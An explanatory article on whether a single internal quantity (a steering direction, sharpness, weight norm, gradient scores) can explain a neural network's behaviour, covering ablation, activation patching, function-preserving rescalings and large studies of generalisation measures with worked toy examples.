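# Explaining AI capabilities and behaviour by a single internal quantity

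## What a single-quantity explanation claims and what would refute it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through many arithmetic steps. These steps use a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, measures its errors with a score called the training loss, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the loss. No person writes the finished program, so nobody knows in advance how it works. Interpretability is the field that studies the inside of trained networks to find out.

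Researchers often propose single-quantity explanations, which attribute something a network can do, or how it behaves, to one measurable number inside it. Candidates include the overall size of the weights, how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a trained solution, and the strength of one pattern in the network's internal state. A single number is easy to measure and plot, and a developer who knew the right one could monitor it for warning signs or adjust it. But the claim that a number explains a behaviour can be weak or strong, and evidence that settles a weak version often doesn't settle a stronger one.

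### Activations, directions and what researchers do with them

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list, called the activation at that layer. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activation at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. Activations change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed once training ends.

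A list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. A direction is a fixed arrow in that space. Much interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to such an arrow, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

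Suppose a researcher wants the direction for formal as against informal writing. She collects a set $P$ of formal texts and a set $N$ of informal ones, runs the model on each text $x$, records the activation $h(x)$ at one chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

This is the difference of means. It points from the typical informal activation to the typical formal one. Dividing $r$ by its own length gives $\hat r$, an arrow of length 1 that points the same way. Three operations then use it:

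- Projection measures how far an activation lies along the direction: $p(x) = \hat r \cdot h(x)$, where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the results".
- Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs: $h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha r$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength.
- Ablation removes the direction: $h'(x) = h(x) - (\hat r \cdot h(x))\,\hat r$.

For example, with two-number activations, if formal texts average (4, 3) and informal texts average (1, −1), then $r$ = (3, 4), its length is 5 and $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activation (2, 1) has projection 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with $\alpha$ = 1 moves this activation to (5, 5), whose projection is 7. Ablating (2, 1) instead gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. Neither operation changes the part of the activation at right angles to $\hat r$.

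The two sets of texts usually differ in more than one respect. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building the contrasting sets automatically, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary and answer format among the common unintended differences, so a "formality" direction may partly be a length direction. Ablation at a single layer may also fail because later layers can restore the same pattern. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), which studies how models represent true and false statements, therefore removes the direction at every layer and every token. Researchers also use "ablation" for cruder removals, such as setting the whole output of one component to zero or to its average value.

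### One number per model, per moment or per input

The formality projection takes a different value for each text, so it can only explain why the same model treats one text differently from another. Other single-quantity explanations assign one number to a whole trained network, and are tested by comparing many networks to see whether those with a higher value do better. The main problem with these comparisons is that networks differ in many ways at once, and size drives many of those differences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that two standard ways of modelling benchmark scores wrongly treat a model's scale as a capability.

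The number may instead describe a network at one moment in training. A researcher follows the network as it learns and checks whether an ability appears when the number rises or falls. Barez and colleagues describe such work on a small two-layer language model. A measure of complexity, computed separately for each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), diverged over training as the heads took on different roles. Such timing is suggestive, but many other things change at the same time during training. According to the survey, the components that carry out an algorithm can also change while the algorithm persists, so an explanation that holds at one moment may not hold later in the same run.

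Evidence from one of these settings does not carry over to another without further argument. Suppose a projection separates formal from informal texts inside one model. That is no reason to think that models with larger average projections write more formally, because another model may not use the same direction or scale.

### Predictor, control knob, sole cause

The weakest claim is that the number predicts the behaviour, which correlation on fresh data can support. A stronger claim is that changing the number changes the behaviour, which needs an intervention such as steering or ablation. The strongest is that the number is the sole cause of the behaviour. This needs both kinds of evidence and a search for other causes, which no single experiment completes. Causal inference formalises the step from predicting to intervening, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this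 to interpretability.

An internal quantity can predict a network's output without affecting it, or affect the output without predicting it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) gives an example of both in a tiny network that takes a number $x$, computes three internal numbers $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$ for every input. The number $h_1$ predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does nothing because the output doesn't depend on it. Since $h_2$ is zero for every input, it predicts nothing, but changing it changes the output. The network produces its output through $h_3$, which both predicts the output and affects it.

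Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for the representation of slang in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features of which few are active at once, and found ten features at one layer that marked slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. They averaged the directions of those features into a single steering direction and generated about 1,080 completions in nine languages. Steering towards informality lowered formality scores in every language. In the six languages not used to find the features, the average fell from 0.548 to 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores came from an AI model and agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.62). But random features did not produce the shift, so the results are good evidence that this direction can be used to control formality.

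Kialy and colleagues' slang result is not evidence for a sole cause, and they do not present it that way. Most of the features they linked to slang belonged to only one language. The single feature with the best balance of precision and recall was right 97% of the time when it was active but caught only 24% of the slang. They conclude that the model has no single "slang neuron".

An internal quantity can also be an unreliable control, changing behaviour as intended on average but not for many individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the prompts from which they derived steering directions. All seven moved behaviour the intended way on average, but results varied widely between samples, and steering often had the opposite of the intended effect.

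### A worked example: a + b

A hypothetical network has two internal numbers, $a$ and $b$, and shows some behaviour exactly when $a + b$ exceeds 1. On ordinary inputs, the two numbers are always both 0 or both 0.8. A researcher who suspects that $a$ explains the behaviour runs the usual tests.

| Input or intervention | a | b | a + b | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
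| Ordinary input, high | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | yes |
| High input, a removed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | no |
| Low input, 1.5 added to a | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | yes |
| High input, b removed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | no |
| Low input, 1.5 added to b | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| New input | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | yes |

On ordinary inputs, $a$ predicts the behaviour without error, removing $a$ always stops the behaviour, and adding 1.5 to $a$ always starts it. In a sense, then, $a$ causes the behaviour. But the input (0, 1.2) also produces the behaviour, even though $a$ is zero there and removing it changes nothing. The same tests on $b$ would have given the same evidence for $b$.

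The size of the push matters. On ordinary inputs $a$ never goes above 0.8, but the researcher added 1.5. If she had raised $a$ from 0 to 0.8, the sum would have been 0.8 and nothing would have happened, and she would have learned that $a$ needs another quantity alongside it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend staying closer to natural values by copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that does not, and then doing the reverse. The first copy tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse copy tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. On ordinary inputs $a$ is necessary to maintain the behaviour but not sufficient to restore it.

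If the ordinary high input is (1.2, 1.2) instead, removal misleads in the opposite direction. Removing $a$ leaves 1.2, so the behaviour continues and $a$ looks idle although the network uses it. The same is true of $b$. The behaviour stops only when both are removed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments which remove components one at a time systematically miss redundant causes. Real networks do contain such causes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that start doing a task when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work out which structures each test can find. Breaking a working run finds every part of an "A and B" arrangement but not of an "A or B" arrangement. Restoring a broken run does the opposite, so they combine the two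 tests.

One number, the sum $a + b$, does govern the behaviour in this example, which favours single-quantity explanations. The difference of means over ordinary inputs is (0.8, 0.8). This points exactly along the sum, and the projection onto it exceeds 0.71 whenever $a + b$ exceeds 1, including for the new input. A researcher who used the difference of means would therefore have got the right answer, though partly by luck. If ordinary high inputs were (0.9, 0.3), the difference of means would lean heavily towards $a$. A cut-off halfway between the two groups would then sit at a projection of 0.47, and the method would miss the input (0, 1.2), which would score 0.38.

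### What a counter-example looks like

The input (0, 1.2) does several kinds of damage at once, and real counter-examples usually do only one of them.

$a$ is zero both here and in (0, 0), but the behaviour appears in only one of the two cases. This refutes the claim that $a$ alone determines whether the behaviour appears. It doesn't refute the claim that $a$ is a useful predictor, since a useful predictor only has to be right most of the time. That claim depends on how often such cases occur.

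The case (0, 1.2) gives the same behaviour as (0.8, 0.8) with a different number. This refutes the claim that the quantity is the only cause of the behaviour, but not the claim that changing the quantity controls it. In practice, this kind of evidence is often the behaviour that remains after ablation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) isolated a direction linked to a model's answers derailing on a test item. Removing it cut the derailments from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) removed a direction for positive versus negative feeling, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at judging film reviews. The remaining behaviour could come from a separate route, or from part of the direction left behind because the researchers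 estimated it imperfectly, so it is weaker evidence than a clean case like (0, 1.2).

A second quantity may pass the same tests, as $b$ does. A quantity can pass them even if the network doesn't use it. Makelov and colleagues' toy network has a direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. For $x$ = 4, the internal numbers $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are (4, 0, 4) and the output is 4. Ablating the mixed direction changes them to (2, −2, 4) and the output to 0, and adding a multiple of the direction raises the output. The mixed direction predicts, removes and steers as well as $h_3$ does, but the edits work only because they push $h_2$ to values it never takes by itself. Removing $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 4, which shows that the network doesn't use the mixed direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports effects of this kind in unmodified language models on natural tasks, when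 an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest effect.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) found several rival explanations that fitted the same behaviour in small networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied real models and found alternative groups of neurons often when the model was unsure of its answer, and less often when it was confident.

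Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, built two steering directions for formality, one from a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts and the other from the main axis of variation in the same activations. The two were close to perpendicular in both models they tried, yet the steered texts got similar formality scores. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the original direction also changed little, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the added vectors had length 1, which may be small compared with the steering vector. When they matched the lengths, the extra vector shifted the raw outputs of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, almost as much as steering had (41 against 44 on their measure). The study gives some reason to doubt that a formality direction is unique, but it does not show that most other directions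 would work as well.

Finally, the relation may fail on new data. Tigges and colleagues found their sentiment direction using simple template sentences. They then swapped its value between a positive and a negative sentence in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model. When they computed the direction as a difference of means, the swap reversed the model's sentiment prediction in 82% of template cases but only 17% of cases on real film reviews. For a direction optimised to cause this reversal, the rate fell from 100% to 54%. Both directions still had an effect on real text, since a random direction reversed the prediction in under 1% of cases, but the template results greatly overstated the size of that effect.

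More ordinary inputs would not have helped the researcher who studied $a$, because $a$ equals $b$ on all of them. She needed an input on which they differ, and to look for one she first had to suspect that something other than $a$ was responsible. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make a related case for studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown in a model's behaviour alongside its internals.

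## Proofs that a quantity can change while the model's behaviour stays the same

In the a + b example, the researcher had to find an input that separated two candidate quantities. For many internal quantities a counter-example exists that needs no such search. A researcher takes a trained network, rewrites its weights or its internal coordinates so that every output stays the same, and measures the quantity again. This kind of rewriting is a function-preserving change. If $f_\theta$ is the function that a network with weights $\theta$ computes, a change $T$ preserves the function when

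$$f_{T(\theta)}(x) = f_\theta(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Suppose a quantity $Q$ equals 4 in a network that does well on unseen examples and 150 in one that does badly, and someone proposes that the low value explains the good network's success. If the good network can be changed so that its $Q$ rises to 150 but its outputs stay the same, then its success doesn't require a low $Q$. The altered network and the bad one would also have the same $Q$, so $Q$ alone cannot explain why one does well and the other does badly. $Q$ may still be a useful predictor, because ordinary training might never produce the altered network.

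### Rescaling weights to change sharpness

The idea that flat solutions do better on unseen examples dates to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997). If the loss hardly rises when the weights move, the network doesn't depend on their exact values, so it can be described more briefly. A network with a short description can memorise fewer accidental details of its training examples. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that most definitions of flatness cannot support this explanation.

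Their argument concerns networks whose hidden units compute $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying $z$ by a positive number multiplies the unit's output by the same number, so one layer's weights can grow tenfold while the next layer's shrink tenfold, and the two changes cancel. The smallest network of this kind has two weights:

$$f(x) = w_2 \cdot \max(0,\, w_1 x)$$

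Training a network with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ to output 1 for the single example $x = 1$ gives the loss $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$ when $w_1$ is positive. Every pair of positive weights with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ has zero loss, and all these pairs give the same function.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Output for x = −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w2 | 0.01 | 1 |
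| Largest curvature | 4 | about 200 |
| Weight norm | about 1.4 | about 10 |

The curvature row comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At any of these solutions it is

$$H = 2\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1 w_2 \\ w_1 w_2 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, equals $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. That gives 4 for (1, 1) and 200.02 for (10, 0.1). The other eigenvalue is zero, because the loss stays at zero along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$. The weight norm is $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, so in this network the largest curvature is always twice the square of the weight norm. The same rescaling therefore counts against both quantities, and a researcher who saw one of them track some behaviour would see the other track it too.

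Dinh and colleagues proved more generally that any solution with some curvature has an equivalent solution whose largest curvature exceeds any chosen number. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many directions steep at once, so ignoring the few steepest ones doesn't help.

A second common measure of sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the solution. Rescaling can raise this measure without changing the function, by moving the solution close to a network with high loss. The weights (0.1, 10) again compute the same function as (1, 1), but they are 0.1 away from (0, 10), which outputs zero for every input and has a loss of 1. Within 0.1 of (1, 1), the loss never exceeds about 0.02. One variant of the measure searches only a randomly chosen subset of directions, and Dinh and colleagues could not find a rescaling that raised it.

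Rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the two-weight network the largest curvature never falls below 4, its value when the two weights are equal. Dinh and colleagues removed this lower limit by also allowing changes to how the weights are represented. Weight normalisation, a common training technique, stores a weight vector $w$ as a length $s$ and a vector $v$ that sets its direction, with $w = s\,v/\lVert v \rVert$. Making $v$ longer leaves $w$ unchanged but makes the loss flatter as a function of $v$. A sharpness value therefore has no fixed meaning unless one states which parameters it refers to.

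### Rescaling inside transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can also be rescaled without changing their behaviour. An attention head computes a query from one token and a key from another, and the product of the two determines which tokens it reads from. Scaling the query weights by $c$ and the key weights by $1/c$ leaves this product unchanged. However, it divides the query gradient by $c$ and multiplies the key gradient by $c$, where a gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Engineers who want a smaller model often rank heads by the size of their gradients and remove the lowest, so a head's score depends on $c$ even though its behaviour doesn't. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that choosing a separate $c$ for each head can produce any ranking of the heads.

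Kim then rescaled trained text classifiers and checked that their predictions stayed the same. Across 66 comparisons, each on one layer, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In the most extreme case, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each of two versions of a film-review sentiment classifier that had made identical predictions. Four of the 22 heads differed between the versions. The version with its original weights fell to 50.92% accuracy, about the level of guessing, while the rescaled version kept 94.84%.

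These results depend partly on how strongly Kim rescaled the weights. In one set of 324 comparisons, the average overlap of the top three heads was 0.79 with the mildest rescaling and 0.51 with the most aggressive. Some software rescales weights in this way, for example when it prepares a model for storage at lower precision. But in eight publicly released models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to even out the paired weights, so training had left them nearly balanced. Although the proof holds for any model that meets its conditions, how much it matters for a particular model depends on how far the weights are from balance, which has to be measured.

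### Changing the coordinates of activations

Activations have no unique coordinates either. If the next step in a network multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, replacing $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $D$, gives the same result because $WD^{-1}Dh = Wh$. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such changes to two small image classifiers without altering any prediction. The cosine similarity between two activations (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) changed by 0.13 on average in a network that reads handwritten digits and by 0.05 in one that classifies photographs. About eight of each activation's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same.

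Cain could use any invertible matrix because only a linear classifier read the layer. Most transformers allow less freedom in changing the activations passed between layers, because each layer first divides the activation by a measure of its overall size. In models that use RMSNorm, a common form of this step, the permitted changes include all rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. A projection onto a difference of means stays the same under these changes because the activation and the direction are transformed together. However, a rotation can change the value of any single entry in the activation.

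Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, turned this into a criterion. A measurement interpreted as a property of the function a model computes must give the same value under every function-preserving change that the model's design permits. Karasan applied the criterion to parallel analysis, a method for counting the main axes of variation in a set of activations.

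Parallel analysis takes the activations of all the tokens in a passage and finds the axes along which they vary most. To judge how much variation counts as real structure, it shuffles the values of each activation entry among the tokens, separately for each entry. This preserves each entry's spread but removes any relation between entries. Starting with the axis of greatest variation, the method counts axes for as long as the real activations vary more than the shuffled ones.

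What counts as an "entry" depends on the coordinates. For example, activations with two entries might all lie on one line, with a variance of 4 along it. If the line runs along the first axis, each activation has the form $(t, 0)$. Shuffling the values of $t$ among the tokens leaves the variance at 4, so the real variance does not exceed the shuffled variance and the count is zero. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns each activation into $(t/\sqrt{2},\, t/\sqrt{2})$. Each entry now has a variance of 2, and shuffling the entries separately gives a round cloud with a variance of about 2 in every direction. The real data still have a variance of 4 along the line, so with enough tokens the count is one.

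Karasan proved the general statement behind this. On average, shuffling preserves the variance of each entry and removes the correlations between entries. A rotation preserves the variances along the main axes but not the variances of the entries. No other shuffle would solve this problem, at least where a model permits every rotation. To behave consistently under rotation while preserving the variance of each entry, a procedure would have to preserve the variance in every direction. Those variances together determine the correlations between entries, so the procedure could not remove those correlations.

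Karasan tested five small open models with up to about 1.7 billion weights: three Qwen models, one SmolLM2 model and one Pythia model. Each model was given a question, an answer and a passage that did or did not contain the evidence for the answer. A scoring method used parallel analysis to count the main axes of the passage's activations, measured how much of the answer's activations lay along those axes, and compared the result with a threshold to decide whether the passage contained the evidence. Karasan then applied five function-preserving changes to each model and confirmed that the models still generated the same text.

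In the median comparison, the number of axes changed for 79% of passages and the yes-or-no decision changed for 26%. A control experiment on the four models that permit all rotations removed a step that rescales each entry, which guaranteed that the variances along the main axes stayed the same before and after the change of coordinates. The count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages, so the shuffled reference must have caused the changes. Random variation in the shuffling had a much smaller effect, since using new shuffles with the original coordinates changed 74 of 1,200 counts and no decisions. The changes in the count were usually small, with a median of 2 axes in the main experiment against a typical count of 39.

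Two other scores, neither of which uses a shuffled reference, changed by less than one part in ten million. One kept the smallest set of main axes that covered 90% of the variance. The other used all the axes but gave less weight to those with little variance, an approach known as ridge shrinkage. Karasan also measured how well each score separated passages with evidence from passages without it, as the chance that a passage with evidence scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is guessing. The stable scores reached medians of 0.697 and 0.712, and the score based on parallel analysis reached 0.703. Failing the criterion did not make that score a worse predictor inside a model whose coordinates stay fixed, but it does mean that the count depends on the coordinates as well as on the model.

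### Steering vectors that have the same effect

Steering raises a similar problem for a model that nobody rewrites. Two different directions in the same model might have the same effect, and then neither could claim to be the model's representation of the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath offer a proof that this is so to a first approximation. Let $o(h)$ be the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token when the activation at some layer is $h$. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along $v$,

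$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation. The null space of $J$ is the set of vectors $v_0$ with $J v_0 = 0$. Adding any of them to $v$ changes nothing in the formula, since $J(v + v_0) = Jv$. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many directions have the same first-order effect.

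Directions that steer a model identically can be very different. Suppose the logits depend only on the first two entries of a three-entry activation. Then (1, 1, 3) and (1, 1, −3) steer the model identically, although their cosine similarity is −0.64, which means they point in partly opposite directions.

The algebra is correct, but how far it applies to real models depends on the proof's assumptions. Language models have many more possible tokens than activation entries (roughly 50,000 against 4,000 in the example Venkatesh and Kurapath give), so $J$ could easily have no null space. They argue that outputs vary along relatively few dimensions, which would leave many directions with almost no effect, though a strong push along one of these directions can make its effect visible. The Jacobian also differs from one prompt to the next, so a vector that does nothing on one prompt may do something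 on another. For two steering vectors to be equivalent in general, their difference must lie in the null space for every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath add an argument that, like Cain's, uses a change of coordinates. If one rewrites the activations $h$ as $Ah$ and adjusts the next layer to match, steering with $Av$ has the same effect that steering with $v$ had before. This redescribes the same direction in a rewritten network, without producing a second direction in the original. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that one can't make this change to a model with fixed weights.

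Venkatesh and Kurapath tested random perpendicular vectors for politeness and humour as well as formality. They scored the generated texts mainly by counting marker words, and the added vectors shifted the scores by only about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. They take this as confirmation that many vectors are equivalent. But the result would look the same if the steering vector itself had no measurable effect on the scores, and several details suggest that it had none.

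Random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector, used alone, produced between 96% and 102% of its score. An arbitrary direction is unlikely to make text as formal or as funny as a direction built for the purpose, so the texts may have scored as highly without any steering. The paper's tables give no scores for unsteered text, so a reader cannot rule this out. The formality scores seem to have been around 0.9 out of 1, judging by the percentages reported with the gaps, which leaves little room for improvement. Venkatesh and Kurapath also expected equivalent vectors to give highly correlated scores, but with ten random vectors per trait the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41.

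One pair of vectors that they count as equivalent has a cosine of −0.54. The three-entry example shows that this is possible in principle. But a vector that points largely against the steering vector should make the text less formal unless the rest of the vector compensates, so treating the pair as equivalent requires evidence that either vector changed the trait at all. The added vectors moved the logits about 54% to 105% as far as steering did, whereas a vector from the null space would not have moved them. So the experiments did not isolate the null space, and the scores were probably too coarse to detect the vectors' effects.

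Braun and colleagues provide better evidence that steering vectors are not unique, because they measured the effect of steering itself and found that it had one on average. None of their seven kinds of prompt produced clearly better vectors than the others, although the vectors often pointed in different directions. This supports only the conclusion that several directions can work about equally well. Each of them may still control the behaviour.

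### Quantities that survive

In the two-weight network, the product $w_1 w_2$ stays at 1 under every rescaling and, when $w_1$ is positive, determines the output for every input. This single quantity is therefore enough to fully explain that network's behaviour. The proofs do not rule out such a quantity in larger networks.

A small correction can sometimes make a varying quantity invariant. Kim multiplied the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient, which cancelled the scaling factors. In the two-weight network at $x = 1$, the output changes with $w_1$ at a rate of $w_2$, which is 1 for the weights (1, 1) and 0.1 for (10, 0.1). Multiplying this rate by $w_1$ gives 1 in both cases. Another correction is to rescale the weights to a standard balanced form before measuring. With either correction, the top three heads stayed the same in all 66 of Kim's comparisons. The local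 learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the low-loss region around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss falls, is in theory also independent of the coordinates.

A quantity can be unaffected by these changes and still be uninformative. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness as the size of the connected region around a solution in which the loss stays low. In the two-weight network, the region with a loss below 0.01 is the strip where $w_1 w_2$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Its area is about 0.46 between $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 = 10$, and each further tenfold increase in $w_1$ adds another 0.46, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that this region is infinite for every non-trivial solution of such networks, so rescaling doesn't change the measure, but all solutions get the same value. Kim's repaired scores have a milder version of the problem. They always select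 the same heads for removal, but removing those heads can still damage the model.

A quantity that fails the test can still predict well if training keeps networks within a narrow range of the possible rescalings. The near-balanced weights in Kim's eight public models suggest that it may. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions training finds tend to be flatter when they generalise well, and *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports a strong correlation between sharpness and test accuracy in its experiments.

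## Correlations across many trained networks

Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness arbitrarily, but sharpness might still predict success among networks trained in the ordinary way. To find out, researchers train many networks, measure one quantity in each, and check whether it ranks the networks by their success on unseen data, called generalisation. They usually measure the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on unseen examples minus the error rate on the training examples.

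Most of these studies score the ranking with Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of networks, the researcher checks whether the one with the higher value of the quantity also has the larger gap:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and about 0 for an unrelated quantity. A $\tau$ of 0.5 means the quantity ranks three out of every four pairs of networks correctly.

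### Forty measures on thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large comparison of generalization measures. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied seven settings: the network's depth, its width, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the number of examples per step, the training algorithm, the penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off units at random during training. Three options for each setting gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeat runs and a second dataset of house numbers brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same training loss, since otherwise the loss would have predicted the gap between training and test accuracy.

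The study tested 40 measures. For some of them, the table gives $\tau$ over all pairs of networks, along with a controlled version that compares only networks differing in a single training choice and then averages the results.

| Measure | τ, all pairs | τ, controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
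| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The sharpness measure depends on how far the weights can move, in proportion to their size, before the training error exceeds 10%. It did about as well on the controlled score as the true generalisation gap with noise of two percentage points added. Path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. The spectral bound is built from the largest amount by which each layer can stretch its input. In theory, networks with a higher spectral bound should generalise worse, but in the experiment they tended to generalise better.

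The controlled score exists because a measure can do well over all pairs just by tracking one choice, such as depth. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that records only a network's depth and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. It would have scored 0.362 over all pairs but only 0.11 on the controlled version, because depth is just one of the seven choices.

Even a high controlled score does not show that a quantity causes better generalisation. A higher learning rate might reduce sharpness and improve generalisation separately, in which case reducing sharpness in some other way would not help. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured how much knowing a quantity reduces uncertainty about which of two networks generalises better, once up to two training choices are known. In the least favourable case, the best sharpness measure removed about 5% of the uncertainty, compared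 with 16% for the true generalisation gap with noise of 0.02. They described their method as only a small step towards identifying causes.

### Failures that averages hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory of generalisation should hold across all the settings it claims to cover, so its worst failure matters more than its average performance. They took pairs of settings that differed in one choice, such as two layers or three, and trained ten networks in each setting. This gave 100 comparisons per pair of settings, and they counted how often each measure wrongly predicted which network generalised better. Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time on at least one pair of settings.

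This is a severe test, because a measure that fails on one pair of settings can still be a useful predictor. Some measures had low error on 90% of the pairs for the house-number images. The failures still count against any claim that one of these measures explains generalisation throughout the range tested. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but most failed to predict the effect of changing depth. Predictions about width were hard to judge, because only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings differed in generalisation by more than the noise.

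The paper also explains how a quantity can predict generalisation without controlling it. A support vector machine sorts inputs $x$ into two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is its list of weights. Among all weights that separate the training examples by a required margin, it picks those with the smallest norm $\lVert w \rVert$. Its error rate is provably at most roughly $\rho \lVert w \rVert / n$, where $\rho$ limits the size of the inputs and $n$ is the number of training examples. Data that are hard to separate force the weights to be large, so the norm helps predict the error. But multiplying $w$ by 10 after training makes the bound ten times larger without changing the label the classifier gives any input.

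Changing the training method can have a similar effect without anyone editing the weights. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 to 50,000 pictures of clothing. With one common training algorithm, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another algorithm, Adam, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and followed no steady trend. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth brought the path norm back above 100,000, and it then fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. These changes in training barely affected the test error. Path norm is unaffected by the layer-by-layer rescaling described in the previous section, so a measure can pass that test and still fail in this way.

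One measure in Zhang and Louis's study was stable under such changes but did not reflect how difficult the data was. Its values were almost the same for handwritten digits, clothing and photographs, although networks make far more errors on photographs. Another measure, an estimate of how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training set, did reflect the difficulty. But it does not depend on the training algorithm, so it cannot explain why one algorithm generalises better than another.

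### Sharpness after the rescaling problem is fixed

Adaptive sharpness moves each weight in proportion to its size, which cancels the effect of rescaling. In the two-weight network, raising both weights by 10% takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11). In both cases the product is 1.21 and the loss is 0.044. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts how well larger and more modern networks generalise. They looked for a strong correlation and, failing that, for a sign that at least the flattest networks generalise well.

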